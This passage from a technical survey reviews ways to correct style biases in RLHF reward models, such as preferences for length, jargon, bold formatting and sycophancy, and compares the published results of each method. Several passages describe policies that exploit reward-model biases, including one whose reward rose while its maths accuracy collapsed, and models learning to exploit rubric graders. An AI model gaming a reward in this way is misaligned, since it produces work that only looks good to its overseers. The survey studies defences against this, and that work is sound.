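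| Feature | Choosing the version with more of it | Disagreeing with the human majority (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |

On average, disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The gap between how often models and people chose the version with the feature fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench barely changed. Almost all the improvement in agreement was on vagueness and jargon, which the models had chosen far more often than people did. Disagreement rose slightly on structure and sycophancy, which Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute to overcorrection, since the models had not favoured those features more than people did.

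They also trained models on pairs for length, jargon and vagueness together. These models chose the longer version 45.2% of the time, down from 60.1% but still above the 33.7% for people. Their RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9% on average.

GPT-4o edited only the rejected response in each training pair, so a reward model could also learn to penalize traces of GPT-4o's editing. The tests couldn't reveal this flaw because GPT-4o had rewritten both versions in each test pair, so any such penalty would cancel out. Training a policy on the corrected models might have exposed the penalty, but the researchers didn't do this.

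Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, addressed only length and made two kinds of edited pair. They started with 50,000 pairs in which the dataset's label favoured the longer response. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote responses to different lengths while keeping their meaning, for example by cutting filler and repetition. If a reward model preferred long response A to short response B, but preferred B once A was cut to B's length, the researchers took this as a sign that length had decided the first comparison. For 47% of the pairs, the preference reversed in more than half of these comparisons. For those pairs, they added training pairs that mark B as better than the shortened A.

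The second kind of pair keeps the length and changes the content. GPT-4o-mini removes details or substitutes other information, and the original is labelled as preferred. Without these pairs, the model would learn to ignore length without learning what to reward instead.

The labels on the first kind of pair come from a reward model's scores. If shortening A removed something useful, or if the reward model scores content inaccurately, the new label is wrong and overrides a dataset label that favoured A. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a clean separation between content and length.

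The researchers tested the retrained model on Arena pairs in which people had preferred a clearly shorter response. It matched people's preferences in 49.3% of pairs, compared with 24.9% for the original model. When the researchers trained only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, the figure was 24.8%. A model that ignored length and could not distinguish good responses from bad ones would score 50%. On RewardBench, where guessing also scores 50%, the reward model scored 48.6% before full retraining and 50.6% after. Full retraining removed the preference for length, but these scores give little sign that the model could judge content before or after.

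Retraining the reward model nevertheless improved the policy. The policy trained with the original reward model beat Llama-2-7B-chat in 28.5% of AlpacaEval comparisons, or 19.0% after adjusting for length. The policy trained with the retrained model won 32.6%, or 37.2% after adjusting, with responses little more than half as long. Shorter responses alone don't explain the improvement, because a policy trained with a reimplementation of ODIN wrote equally short responses and won only 11.3% of its comparisons. Training on pairs of equal length may have improved the reward model in a way that RewardBench doesn't measure.

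### Borrowing responses from other prompts

Both of these methods work only on features the developer has listed. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, avoid the list by showing the reward model responses alongside prompts they weren't written for. Their labels follow three rules:

- If both responses belong to the prompt, the original label stands.
- If only one belongs to the prompt, that one wins.
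- If neither belongs to the prompt, the label is a tie.

Suppose people preferred an answer with bold text to a plain one when the question was about tax. If the same two answers are paired with a prompt about sleep, both are useless, so they should tie. A reward model that adds 0.41 points for bold text whatever the prompt will wrongly score the bold answer higher. It will make the same mistake with any other feature it rewards regardless of the prompt, so the developer doesn't need to know that bold text is the problem.

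The method needs no new writing or labelling. It adds two pairs of responses from elsewhere in the dataset to each prompt's own pair, giving six responses and 15 possible comparisons. One is the original comparison. Another eight compare one of the prompt's own responses with a borrowed one, and the prompt's own response wins. The remaining six compare two borrowed responses and are treated as ties.

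With these additions, a reward model built on Gemma-2-9b-it, a Google language model, improved from 80.6% to 84.2% on RewardBench. The policy trained with it improved from 7.27 to 8.31 on MT-Bench, a conversation test that a language model scores out of 10, and from 33.5% to 52.5% on length-controlled AlpacaEval. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also calls the approach effective. These are overall scores, so they don't show how much less each style feature affects the reward.

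Liu and colleagues prove that their labels rule out any effect of features whose appeal doesn't depend on the prompt. But a reward model could satisfy every new label by checking whether a response is on topic and, if it is, preferring bold text as before. The mismatched pairs that Singhal and colleagues tried follow the second rule, and they weakened the preference for length but didn't remove it. Kim and colleagues make a related criticism of RRM and of *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, by Cai, Zhu and colleagues, arguing that random or loosely controlled pairs can't fully separate length from content.

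The same loophole lets the reward model keep favouring style that suits the prompt. RRM's labels still allow it to prefer numbered steps in a recipe, where they are more useful than in a letter of condolence. RRM is more likely to weaken the preference for qualities that improve almost any response, such as clear sentences, because its ties rate a clear answer and a muddled one as equal when both answer the wrong question. The model therefore has to learn from the original pairs that clarity matters when the answer is relevant.

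*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) combines ties with edited pairs in a method called Crome. The ties place two responses under an irrelevant prompt, as in RRM. The edits improve or worsen a response on one attribute of quality at a time, so that the reward model learns to notice each attribute. The developer therefore has to list the attributes that make a response good, which may be easier than listing those that make it superficially attractive. But if an edit that makes an answer more complete also makes it longer, the edited pairs could themselves teach the reward model to prefer longer answers.

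Comparing responses across prompts may also help with a bias that comparisons within a single prompt don't correct. Wang, Shi and colleagues argue in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model can learn to give a format a bonus because the Bradley–Terry loss compares only responses to the same prompt. If every response to a request for an academic paper is written as one, the reward model can give them all a bonus for that format without misranking any training pair. A policy may then earn the bonus by writing an academic paper when someone asks for a brief.

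One remedy gives the reward model an extra output that reads only the prompt and estimates the average score of its responses. An added term in the loss pulls each score towards that average, and the developer subtracts the average during reinforcement learning. In one example, the prompt asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary reward model scored a technology article slightly above an advertisement (−3.01 against −3.15), while the corrected model scored the advertisement higher (−4.19 against −5.76). Training must have caused this change, because subtracting the same amount from every response to a prompt can't reorder them. The developer doesn't have to specify which format to correct for. However, one reordered example is weak evidence that the method works in general.

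### A separate score for length

A developer can also let the reward model learn the preference for length in a part that can be discarded. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), by Shen and colleagues, was an early version of this idea. They plotted the scores of 4,000 responses and found that longer ones generally scored higher. To correct this, they used a product of experts, in which a small model learns the bias and a larger one learns the intended reward. The two models are trained together by adding their scores in the Bradley–Terry formula, which is equivalent to multiplying the odds that each model implies.

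*ODIN* uses one model with two output layers, or heads. The quality head gives a score r_Q and the length head gives a score r_L. The ranking loss applies to their sum:

ranking loss = −log σ([r_Q(chosen) + r_L(chosen)] − [r_Q(rejected) + r_L(rejected)])

By itself, this loss doesn't determine which head learns what, because any division of the total between them fits the labels equally well. A second term pushes length into one head:

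length loss = |corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length)

The correlations are computed across the responses in each training batch. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. A third term keeps the two heads' weights at right angles, so that the heads draw on different parts of the model's internal representation. During reinforcement learning, the developer discards the length head and uses only r_Q. This resembles an arena ranking that estimates a coefficient for length and then leaves it out of the ranking.

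The researchers trained the model on 22,065 pairs from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written and rated by volunteers. People had chosen the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. The rank correlation between score and length (Kendall's tau) fell from 0.42 with an ordinary reward model to 0.01 with the quality head, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

The small drop in accuracy combines two larger, opposite changes. When people had chosen the longer response, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4%, and when they had chosen the shorter one, it rose from 39.3% to 45.4%. The quality head still does worse than chance when people chose the shorter response, although its scores have almost no overall correlation with length. It may still reward some features that accompany length, or people may choose shorter responses for reasons that the model can't detect.

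The researchers plotted each policy's win rate against its average length and asked which method did best at any given length. With GPT-4 as the judge, ODIN beat ordinary reward models with penalties for length. Eight college students also preferred ODIN's policies when they compared policies of similar average length on 60 prompts. Their instructions listed brevity among the criteria, but matching the lengths limits how much that could have helped ODIN.

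A developer using ODIN has to choose a style feature and measure it numerically. If that feature is correlated with quality, removing it from the score also removes some information about quality. For example, if the correlation between quality and length is ρ, a score uncorrelated with length can have a correlation with quality of at most √(1 − ρ²). This limit is 0.95 when ρ = 0.3, so little is lost, but it falls to 0.80 when ρ = 0.6. A thorough answer then loses the part of its reward that could have been predicted from its length.

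### Letting the prompt set the weight

Some questions need longer answers than others, so Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, keep the length score and vary its influence. They add a third head that reads only the prompt x and produces a weight, w(x):

r(x, y) = r_Q(x, y) + w(x) · r_L(x, y)

Their example of a question that calls for a direct answer is why garlic tastes spicy when it contains no pepper. They think people who ask for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old usually want more detail.

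They tested the method on WebGPT, splitting the test pairs into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" groups by the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. The table compares the method with an ordinary reward model, balancing the training data by length, and ODIN.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors, length-sensitive pairs | Errors, length-neutral pairs |
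|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19% | 64% |
| Length-balanced | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44% | 37% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45% | 39% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30% | 47% |

Balancing and ODIN more than doubled the errors on length-sensitive pairs, which Bu and colleagues see as overcorrection. The adaptive model made fewer errors on these pairs and had the highest overall accuracy, though only by one percentage point. Its correlation with length was also the closest to zero, even though it deliberately uses length. An overall correlation can therefore hide effects that differ from prompt to prompt.

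GPT-4o then compared each of the resulting policies with one trained on the ordinary reward model. The adaptive policy won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, the ODIN policy won 28% and lost 31%, and the balanced policy won 25% and lost 45%. A judge biased toward longer responses could produce that order, since the three policies' responses averaged 228, 206 and 125 tokens respectively. But the ordinary policy's responses were even longer, averaging 261 tokens, and it lost to the adaptive policy more often than it won.

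The adaptive method is the most direct answer to the objection that length sometimes matters, but it learns how much length matters from the same votes that contain the bias. Suppose people who read legal advice are impressed by long answers they don't finish. The prompt head will learn to put a high weight on length for legal questions, just as it would if the extra detail were useful. Bu and colleagues show that across four Reddit advice forums, their model's reliance on length follows the correlation between length and people's ratings, which reflects people's bias as well as their needs. The grouping of test pairs has the same weakness, because it depends on which response people chose.

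A weight that depends only on the prompt is also the same for two people who ask the same question but want different amounts of detail. For such prompts, a distributional reward model could at least indicate that people disagree. Bu and colleagues add that some combinations of model and dataset did not lead to excessive length in preliminary experiments, so a developer should first check that there is a bias to correct.

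### Removing style from the internal representation

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only if the two are independent, so it also captures nonlinear relationships that the correlation in ODIN's length term can miss.

InfoRM, which Miao and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses mutual information to compress the reward model's internal representation of a response. Training keeps information that helps predict the preference label and discards as much of the rest as possible, so the developer doesn't need to specify which features to remove. But Li and colleagues object that nothing in this procedure specifically targets style. If people choose the longer response two times out of three, length helps predict the label, so training favors keeping it.

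Their own method, called DIR, names the feature and aims to maximise

I(predicted preference; prompt and responses) − λ · I(predicted preference; feature)

where I is mutual information and λ sets the strength of the correction. Maximising the first term amounts to ordinary reward model training. The second is too hard to calculate exactly, so the researchers estimate an upper limit for it. A small classifier looks at the difference between the internal representations of two responses and predicts which is longer, or which contains the flattering phrase. The reward model incurs a penalty when the classifier does well. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model so that the classifier fails, and it takes about a third longer than ordinary training.

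Li and colleagues planted a sycophancy bias by adding "Yes, you are right." to one response, usually the chosen one, in some of the training pairs. At test time, they added it to the rejected response. The table shows how often each reward model still picked the right response when the phrase had been on the chosen side 70% of the time during training.

| Training pairs with the phrase | Ordinary | InfoRM | DIR |
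|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83.1% | 86.6% | 85.1% |
| 40% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 88.6% |
| 80% | 79.7% | 84.0% | 86.2% |

DIR was the most accurate in two of the three rows, but part of its advantage seems to have little to do with resisting flattery. When the phrase appeared equally often on chosen and rejected responses, and so did not help predict the label, DIR still beat the ordinary model by 4.3 points in the 40% condition, compared with 6.0 points in the table. The test also makes style easy to separate from quality, because the phrase is always the same and is unrelated to the content, whereas real agreement is sometimes correct.

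Length bias was harder to remove. On RM-Bench, the correlation between length and reward was 0.53 for an ordinary reward model and 0.47 with DIR, the lowest of the methods tested. The policy trained with DIR averaged 66.2% on nine benchmarks, up from 62.8% before training, but a single trivia test accounted for about three-quarters of the gain. On Arena-Hard, its responses averaged 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the starting model.

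A larger λ removes more of the bias. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, where style favours the correct answer in easy comparisons and the wrong one in hard comparisons.

| λ | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.9% | 73.6% | 47.9% |
| 10 | 74.9% | 71.3% | 64.4% |

The stronger setting lowers accuracy on easy comparisons, and Li and colleagues consider it too restrictive for these comparisons. But a reward model that ignored style would be equally accurate on all three kinds of comparison, and the stronger setting comes closer to that. Better evidence of harm is the 2.3-point drop on normal comparisons, where style gives no help, and a significant drop on RewardBench that the researchers attribute to overcorrection. Penalizing a feature is likely to do some harm when the feature is linked to quality. A classifier can often guess which response is longer from how much each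 one covers, so a strong penalty for revealing length also pushes the reward model to become less sensitive to completeness.

DIR can target several features by adding a classifier for each. When 40% of training pairs contained the phrase, correcting for sycophancy alone raised accuracy on the planted-phrase test from 82.6% to 88.6%, while correcting for both length and sycophancy raised it only to 84.4%. When 80% of pairs contained the phrase, the joint correction kept most of the benefit.

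Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to separate style from substance without naming any feature. Their method, CausalRM, splits the internal representation into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part. The reward depends only on the causal part, which training compresses as in InfoRM. A second head learns to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, and training changes the representation to make that head fail. A third component reconstructs the original representation from both parts, which prevents the model from deleting information.

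In its developers' tests, CausalRM correctly predicted 72.3% of preferences in unseen conversations, compared with 70.6% for an ordinary reward model. After reinforcement learning on maths problems, the policy trained with CausalRM got 74.0% of answers right, compared with 67.8% for the policy trained with the ordinary reward model and 66.9% before training. The policy trained with InfoRM fell to 48.0% as its reward rose. That result comes from a competitor's experiment, but it shows that compressing the representation doesn't reliably prevent reward hacking.

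Yang and colleagues also added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones. When they added it to test responses at random, the ordinary reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than one trained on clean data. The drop was 4.0 points for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM.

The method's design doesn't guarantee a result this good. Training removes from the non-causal part anything that predicts the label, and reconstruction discourages the model from discarding it altogether. A stylistic feature that predicts people's choices is therefore likely to end up in the causal part, where it can affect the reward. Compression can remove it only if substance already explains those choices well enough to make the feature redundant. That is plausible for a planted phrase, which is unrelated to quality, but less so for length when the reward model can't judge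 an argument directly and length remains one of its better clues.

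## Taking style out of the score afterwards

A developer who lacks the data to retrain a reward model, or does not want to, can correct the finished model instead. Several methods estimate how much a feature such as length adds to the score, then remove some or all of that amount. The simplest need only the scores, while others edit the model's internal representation. A more drastic option is to replace the single score with a sum of scores on stated criteria.

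### Subtracting the effect of length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a reward has two parts:

r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(length of y)

Here r* is the reward the response deserves and b is a bonus that depends only on length. The researchers estimate the bonus by fitting a curve to the scores and lengths of many responses. They then subtract the curve's value at each response's length from that response's score.

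An invented example with four responses and a straight line shows the effect.

| Response | Words | Score | Line at that length | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.2 | 1.3 | −0.1 |
| B | 200 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| C | 300 | 2.0 | 2.3 | −0.3 |
| D | 400 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

The best-fitting line rises by 0.5 points per 100 words. D has the highest original score, but it is only slightly higher than the line predicts for D's length. The correction puts B first and moves A, the shortest response, ahead of C.

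This ranking is right only if longer responses are no better on average than shorter ones. If every extra 100 words really adds 0.2 points of value, the undeserved bonus is only 0.3 points per 100 words, and subtracting it leaves D first, with 1.7 points to B's 1.5. Huang and colleagues allow for this with a constant that scales the correction, which would be 0.6 here. But a developer can't work out from the scores alone how much value length adds.

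In practice, the researchers use LOWESS, which fits a separate line around each length, giving the most weight to responses of similar length, so the resulting curve can bend. Calibrating 300,000 scored responses took 30 seconds on one CPU, and a few hundred responses were enough for a useful correction.

Across 33 reward models, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length on RewardBench from 0.29 to 0.02. Benchmark scores rose by 2.9 points on average, or 3.1 when the researchers applied a fixed length penalty first. But always choosing the shorter response is right on 60% of RewardBench pairs, so a reward model can gain accuracy there just by favouring short responses. Scores rose slightly further when the researchers subtracted 1.4 times the estimated bonus.

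A common alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty per character, but reward models use different scales. A penalty of 0.001 points left the correlation between score and length unchanged at 0.31 for Eurus-RM-7B, whose scores can reach hundreds of points. The same penalty moved the correlation for NCSOFT's reward model from almost zero to −0.30. The fitted curve left both models with correlations close to zero.

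The correction also helped when Huang and colleagues used the scores to choose pairs for DPO. In one of four experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses grew from 1,967 to 2,404 characters with the original scores, but shrank to 1,867 with the corrected ones. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 41.8% with the original scores, 50.0% with the fixed penalty and 51.4% with the fitted curve. The curve beat the penalty in all four experiments, by 1.4 to 4.2 points.

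The same method can correct for formatting. Fitting a curve to the number of headings, lists and bold passages raised RewardBench scores by 1.9 points. Correcting for length and formatting together raised them by 2.6 points, less than correcting for length alone. The researchers suggest this is because length and formatting are correlated and the method gives them equal importance.

### The shape of the curve

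Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fit the curve with a small neural network whose only input is the response's length. Their method, FiMi-RM, then retrains the reward model instead of only correcting its scores afterwards. The loss combines the usual Bradley–Terry term with a penalty for any correlation between the scores and the fitted curve. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps, so that the curve reflects changes in the reward model.

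The curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened or fell slightly. A straight line through such data would correct too little for length among short responses and too much among long ones. Huang and colleagues' curve can also bend, but Zhao and colleagues compared their method with ODIN and a fixed penalty instead.

After the correction, the accuracy of a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 80.7% to 73.6% when people had chosen the longer response and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% when they had chosen the shorter one. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.8%. A policy trained by DPO on the corrected model's labels wrote 174 tokens on average, compared with 254 for a policy trained with the ordinary reward model and 244 for one trained with ODIN. Its length-controlled win rate against the starting model was 62.2%, compared with 58.6% with the ordinary reward model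 and 58.9% with ODIN. The responses in these experiments were mostly shorter than 300 tokens, so the curve may have a different shape for the much longer responses of current chatbots.

Both methods fit one curve to responses to many different prompts, which can confuse the effect of length with differences between prompts. Suppose requests for essays get long responses that score about 4, and factual questions get short responses that score about 1. The fitted curve will rise steeply even if length has no effect on the reward model's scores for essays. Subtracting the curve would then penalise the longer of two essays.

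Fein and colleagues found signs of this problem when they tested Huang and colleagues' method with five reward models and 64 responses to each AlpacaEval prompt. Across all prompts, the correction cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among responses to the same prompt, it rose from 0.10 to 0.12. The smallest Skywork model went from a slight preference for longer responses (0.09) to a clearer preference for shorter ones (−0.23). Fein and colleagues have a competing method, but their comparison measures what matters for training, since training reinforces responses that score higher than the policy's other responses to the same prompt.

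### Removing a direction from the representation

A reward model usually computes its score in a final linear step. It represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, h, multiplies each number by its weight in a second list, w, and adds the results to get the score, w · h. If one direction in this representation tracks verbosity, a developer can measure how much the score depends on that direction and remove the dependence.

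Fein and colleagues estimate the direction from examples with and without a feature:

p = mean of h with the feature − mean of h without it, scaled to length 1

They then subtract each response's component in that direction:

corrected h = h − α(p · h)p

The product p · h measures how strongly a response shows the feature, and α sets the strength of the correction. Setting α = 1 removes the component entirely. When the final step is linear, the correction changes the score by −α(p · h)(w · p), where w · p is the reward model's weight on the feature. If padding raises p · h by 3 and the weight is 0.2, padding adds 0.6 points and a full correction removes them. If the weight is negative, the correction adds back points that the feature had subtracted.

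Fein and colleagues used this method to correct both older reward models that favour long responses and newer ones that penalise them. They estimated the direction for length by comparing verbose and concise correct solutions to the same maths problems. The table shows how often each reward model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one, before and after the correction.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
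|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The correction closed most of the gap for three of the newer models and had little effect on the fourth. It also removed the DeBERTa model's preference for length, but that model then did slightly worse than guessing on both kinds of solution.

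The researchers estimated the hedging direction from answers with and without the phrase "I'm not entirely sure". Before the correction, hedging a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average. After it, the average effect was close to zero, and effects on individual models ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

The correction also made some preferences for confidence more sensible. On one set of general-knowledge questions, Skywork-V2 Llama 8B originally preferred the direct version of a correct answer almost regardless of whether it could identify that answer. After the correction, it preferred the direct version 74% of the time when it could and 23% when it couldn't. The researchers used the same stock phrase to find the direction and to run these tests. They also examined 257 cases from RewardBench 2, which has more varied text, where the correction changed the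 preferred response. GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred responses as more uncertain than the ones they replaced (3.3 out of 10 versus 2.4).

Removing all of a direction can also destroy useful information. The researchers tried to make reward models prefer high-confidence labels on questions the models could judge and low-confidence labels on others. For Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B, full removal raised the correlation between the preferred label and accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-V2 Llama 8B, which started at 0.35, full removal lowered it to 0.13, while half-strength removal left it unchanged.

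Results for the order of answer options were mixed. When the options appeared in a sentence, the gap in maths accuracy between first and last place fell from 37 points to 9 for the DeBERTa model, but only from 24 to 19 for Skywork-V2 Llama 8B.

To check for side effects, Fein and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench 2. Averaged over the five models, it was 70.1% before any correction and 69.3% with the corrections for length, hedging and order combined. The loss of 0.8 points was well below the five points they had decided in advance to accept, though that was a loose standard. Among the four newer models, the Allen Institute model lost the most from the length correction, falling from 79.8% to 77.9%. The correlation between its scores and response length also rose on this benchmark, from 0.37 to 0.44. Removing a penalty for long responses would be expected to raise the correlation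 somewhat, but the researchers can't tell from this test whether the new level is right.

They also tested the correction with best-of-64 sampling. For AlpacaEval, they estimated a new direction from the longest and shortest responses to each prompt, because a direction learned from maths may not suit open-ended writing. The correction improved the length-controlled win rate for four reward models, but the Allen Institute model's corrected selections won only 46.2% of comparisons with its uncorrected ones. On maths problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all of that gain came from the DeBERTa model, and the newer models' results changed by at most 0.2 points.

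### Why agreement is harder to remove

For sycophancy, the researchers estimated a direction by comparing answers that agreed with the user's suggestion with answers that didn't. Removing this direction made some reward models less likely to accept a wrong suggestion, but also less likely to accept a right one. On BIG-bench, a collection of reasoning tasks, the correction reduced how often Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B favoured the user's wrong answer from 36.5% to 16.0% of the questions it could otherwise judge correctly. On questions it would otherwise have judged incorrectly, the correction also reduced how often it accepted the user's right answer, from 57.0% to 16.8%.

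The direction represents agreement in general, but the developer wants to remove only agreement with false claims. Telling the two apart requires information about whether the user is right. Fein and colleagues tested whether a linear classifier could do this using the reward model's internal representation. Its AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. For telling verbose solutions from concise ones, the AUROC was between 0.84 and 1.00.

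The researchers also consider the preference for particular language models' writing too complex for this kind of correction, because it is mixed up with content and varies between prompts. The evidence for this is weaker. A linear classifier could partly recognise the style, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.85. Removing one direction lowered this to between 0.53 and 0.62, about as close to chance as the length classifiers came after the same treatment. The researchers didn't report how this affected rewards, so the method might still reduce the bias.

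### Switching off features and editing weights

A direction estimated from averages can combine formatting with other differences between the examples. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to isolate formatting using the separate features that sparse autoencoders find in a model's representation. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 responses in Markdown and remove the markup to make plain versions. They picked the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the markup, and set them to zero whenever the reward model scored a response. One of these features responds to the asterisks that mark bold text.

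The table shows average accuracy on RM-Bench for six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (style favours the correct answer) | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Normal (same style) | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Hard (style favours the incorrect answer) | 46.2% | 53.5% |

The gap between easy and hard comparisons shrank from 42 points to 30, so most of the models' reliance on style remained. One reason is that RM-Bench also varies the amount of detail, which the ten features weren't chosen to detect.

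The choice of features matters. Sun and colleagues identified features in a Skywork model and switched them off in another model, Tulu. Tulu's accuracy on hard comparisons rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but its accuracy on normal comparisons fell from 73.8% to 63.4%, which suggests that it had been using the same features to judge content.

Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain responses at each layer they edited, which reduced overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%. This method subtracts the same amount from every response, even those with no formatting, and later layers then process the distorted result. Fein and colleagues' method edits only the final representation and removes a different amount from each response, so this failure isn't evidence against it.

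Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, leave the representation alone and edit the final weights:

new w = w − αPw

Here P projects the weights onto the space spanned by several unwanted directions, so Pw is the part of the weights that rewards them. If the final step is linear, subtracting Pw from the weights is equivalent to removing those directions from every response's representation, but the developer makes the change only once.

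The directions come from pairs of good and flawed responses on law, policy and compliance. Lawyers and law students helped prepare the pairs. The flawed response had nearly the same length and structure as the good one but had a fault such as citing fake authority or dropping necessary caveats. For each reward model, the researchers chose three or four kinds of flaw that it handled badly. Each kind had about 20 training pairs, and the researchers estimated each direction only from pairs in which the model had preferred the flawed response.

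Averaged over the published results for eight reward models, accuracy on the chosen flaws rose from 62% to 86%. The paper's summary gives a slightly smaller gain of 21.1 points. Accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons rose from 56% to 62%, but the researchers used RM-Bench results when choosing α, so this isn't an independent test.

HARVE didn't help overall with flaws it hadn't targeted: on a separate set of pairs in which polished writing hides a mistake, average accuracy fell slightly, from 79.8% to 78.7%. The researchers also tried removing a single general style direction, estimated by comparing long and short responses. This lowered average accuracy on the targeted flaws by 0.8 points, while removing the full set of directions raised it by 16.7 points in the same experiment. A reward model can prefer fake citations for reasons that have little to do with how long or elaborate a response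 is.

### Replacing the score with named criteria

All these corrections start from a score whose ingredients nobody has listed. A rubric reward starts with the list. A language model grades a response on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the grades:

r(x, y) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, derived 329 criteria from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. They wanted each criterion to cover one behaviour, so overly harsh and overly soft feedback are separate criteria. They used 89 of the criteria in their experiments, mostly ones on which responses differed noticeably.

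Developers of earlier rubric rewards typically chose the weights by hand. Gaebler and colleagues instead asked a language model to rank responses according to the constitution, then found the weights that best predicted its rankings. They did this separately for three models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model graded and ranked the responses, and was later fine-tuned on the responses that the resulting reward scored highest.

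The fitted reward favoured sycophancy, even though the constitution discourages it. In an ordinary reward model this preference would be spread across the network's weights, but here a developer could see it as a number and change it. When the researchers penalised sycophancy instead, the trained models became much less sensitive to users' stated opinions, including on topics that weren't in the training data.

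This worked partly because of how they measured sycophancy. The grader compared a response with new responses to the same prompt without the user's opinion, and scored how much the substance changed. A response that agrees with a user who is right shouldn't lose points, because the model would have given the same answer anyway. Fein and colleagues' direction couldn't distinguish this kind of agreement from sycophancy.

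A rubric can also limit how much bias the weights pick up from the labels. When Gaebler and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on preference labels with a gender bias, the models largely reproduced it, while rubric rewards passed on much less. The same reasoning applies to style, because the weights can't directly reward formatting if no criterion measures it.

Formatting can still affect the grades. Suppose a grader gives answers with bold text an extra 0.2 points for accuracy, and accuracy has a weight of 2. Bold text then adds 0.4 points to the score, although it isn't in the rubric, and setting the weight on a formatting criterion to zero wouldn't remove them. Human annotators made a similar mistake when they marked irrelevant responses as less factual. Language models asked for an overall preference also have strong biases, such as GPT-4 Turbo's preference for bold text, and they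 may carry these into their grades for individual criteria. Gaebler and colleagues cite earlier findings that models can learn to exploit rubrics graded by language models. A developer could check for formatting bias by grading counterfactual pairs on every criterion to see whether a change in format moves grades it shouldn't affect.

### Cost and coverage

The methods need different kinds of access to the reward model, and each has its own blind spots.

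| Method | What the developer needs | Added cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted curve | Scores and lengths for a few hundred responses | Seconds on a CPU | Value that comes with length, and effects that vary between prompts |
| FiMi-RM | Preference pairs and the model's weights | Retraining | The same |
| Removing a direction | The internal representation and, for most datasets, 500 examples | Very little | Biases that no single direction captures |
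| SteerRM | A suitable sparse autoencoder and 500 pairs | Extra computation for each response | Features the autoencoder doesn't separate |
| HARVE | The final weights and about 20 pairs per flaw | None after the edit | Flaws with no examples |
| Rubric | Written criteria and a language model to grade them | Dozens of grades per response | Behaviour outside the rubric, and the grader's biases |

A developer who can see only a reward model's scores can use only the fitted curve or a rubric. A developer with full access to the model can try removing a direction first to correct for length or hedging, since this takes little work, provided they also check scores among responses to the same prompt.

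The evidence that these corrections improve a policy is uneven. Huang, Zhao, Gaebler and their colleagues trained policies with their corrected rewards, and Fein and colleagues used theirs to choose among responses a language model had already written. The tests of SteerRM and HARVE used only prepared responses, so they can't show what a policy trained with the edited reward models would learn to exploit.

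## Whether a correction removes a bias or moves it

A developer usually checks a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses, such as the pairs in RewardBench. The policy trained with that model then writes new responses, which may differ from the fixed set in ways that matter. Lamparth and colleagues call the fixed set the audit distribution and the new responses the policy-induced distribution. They argue that a correction can pass every test on the audit distribution and still leave the policy with a different bias, an outcome they call reward bias substitution.

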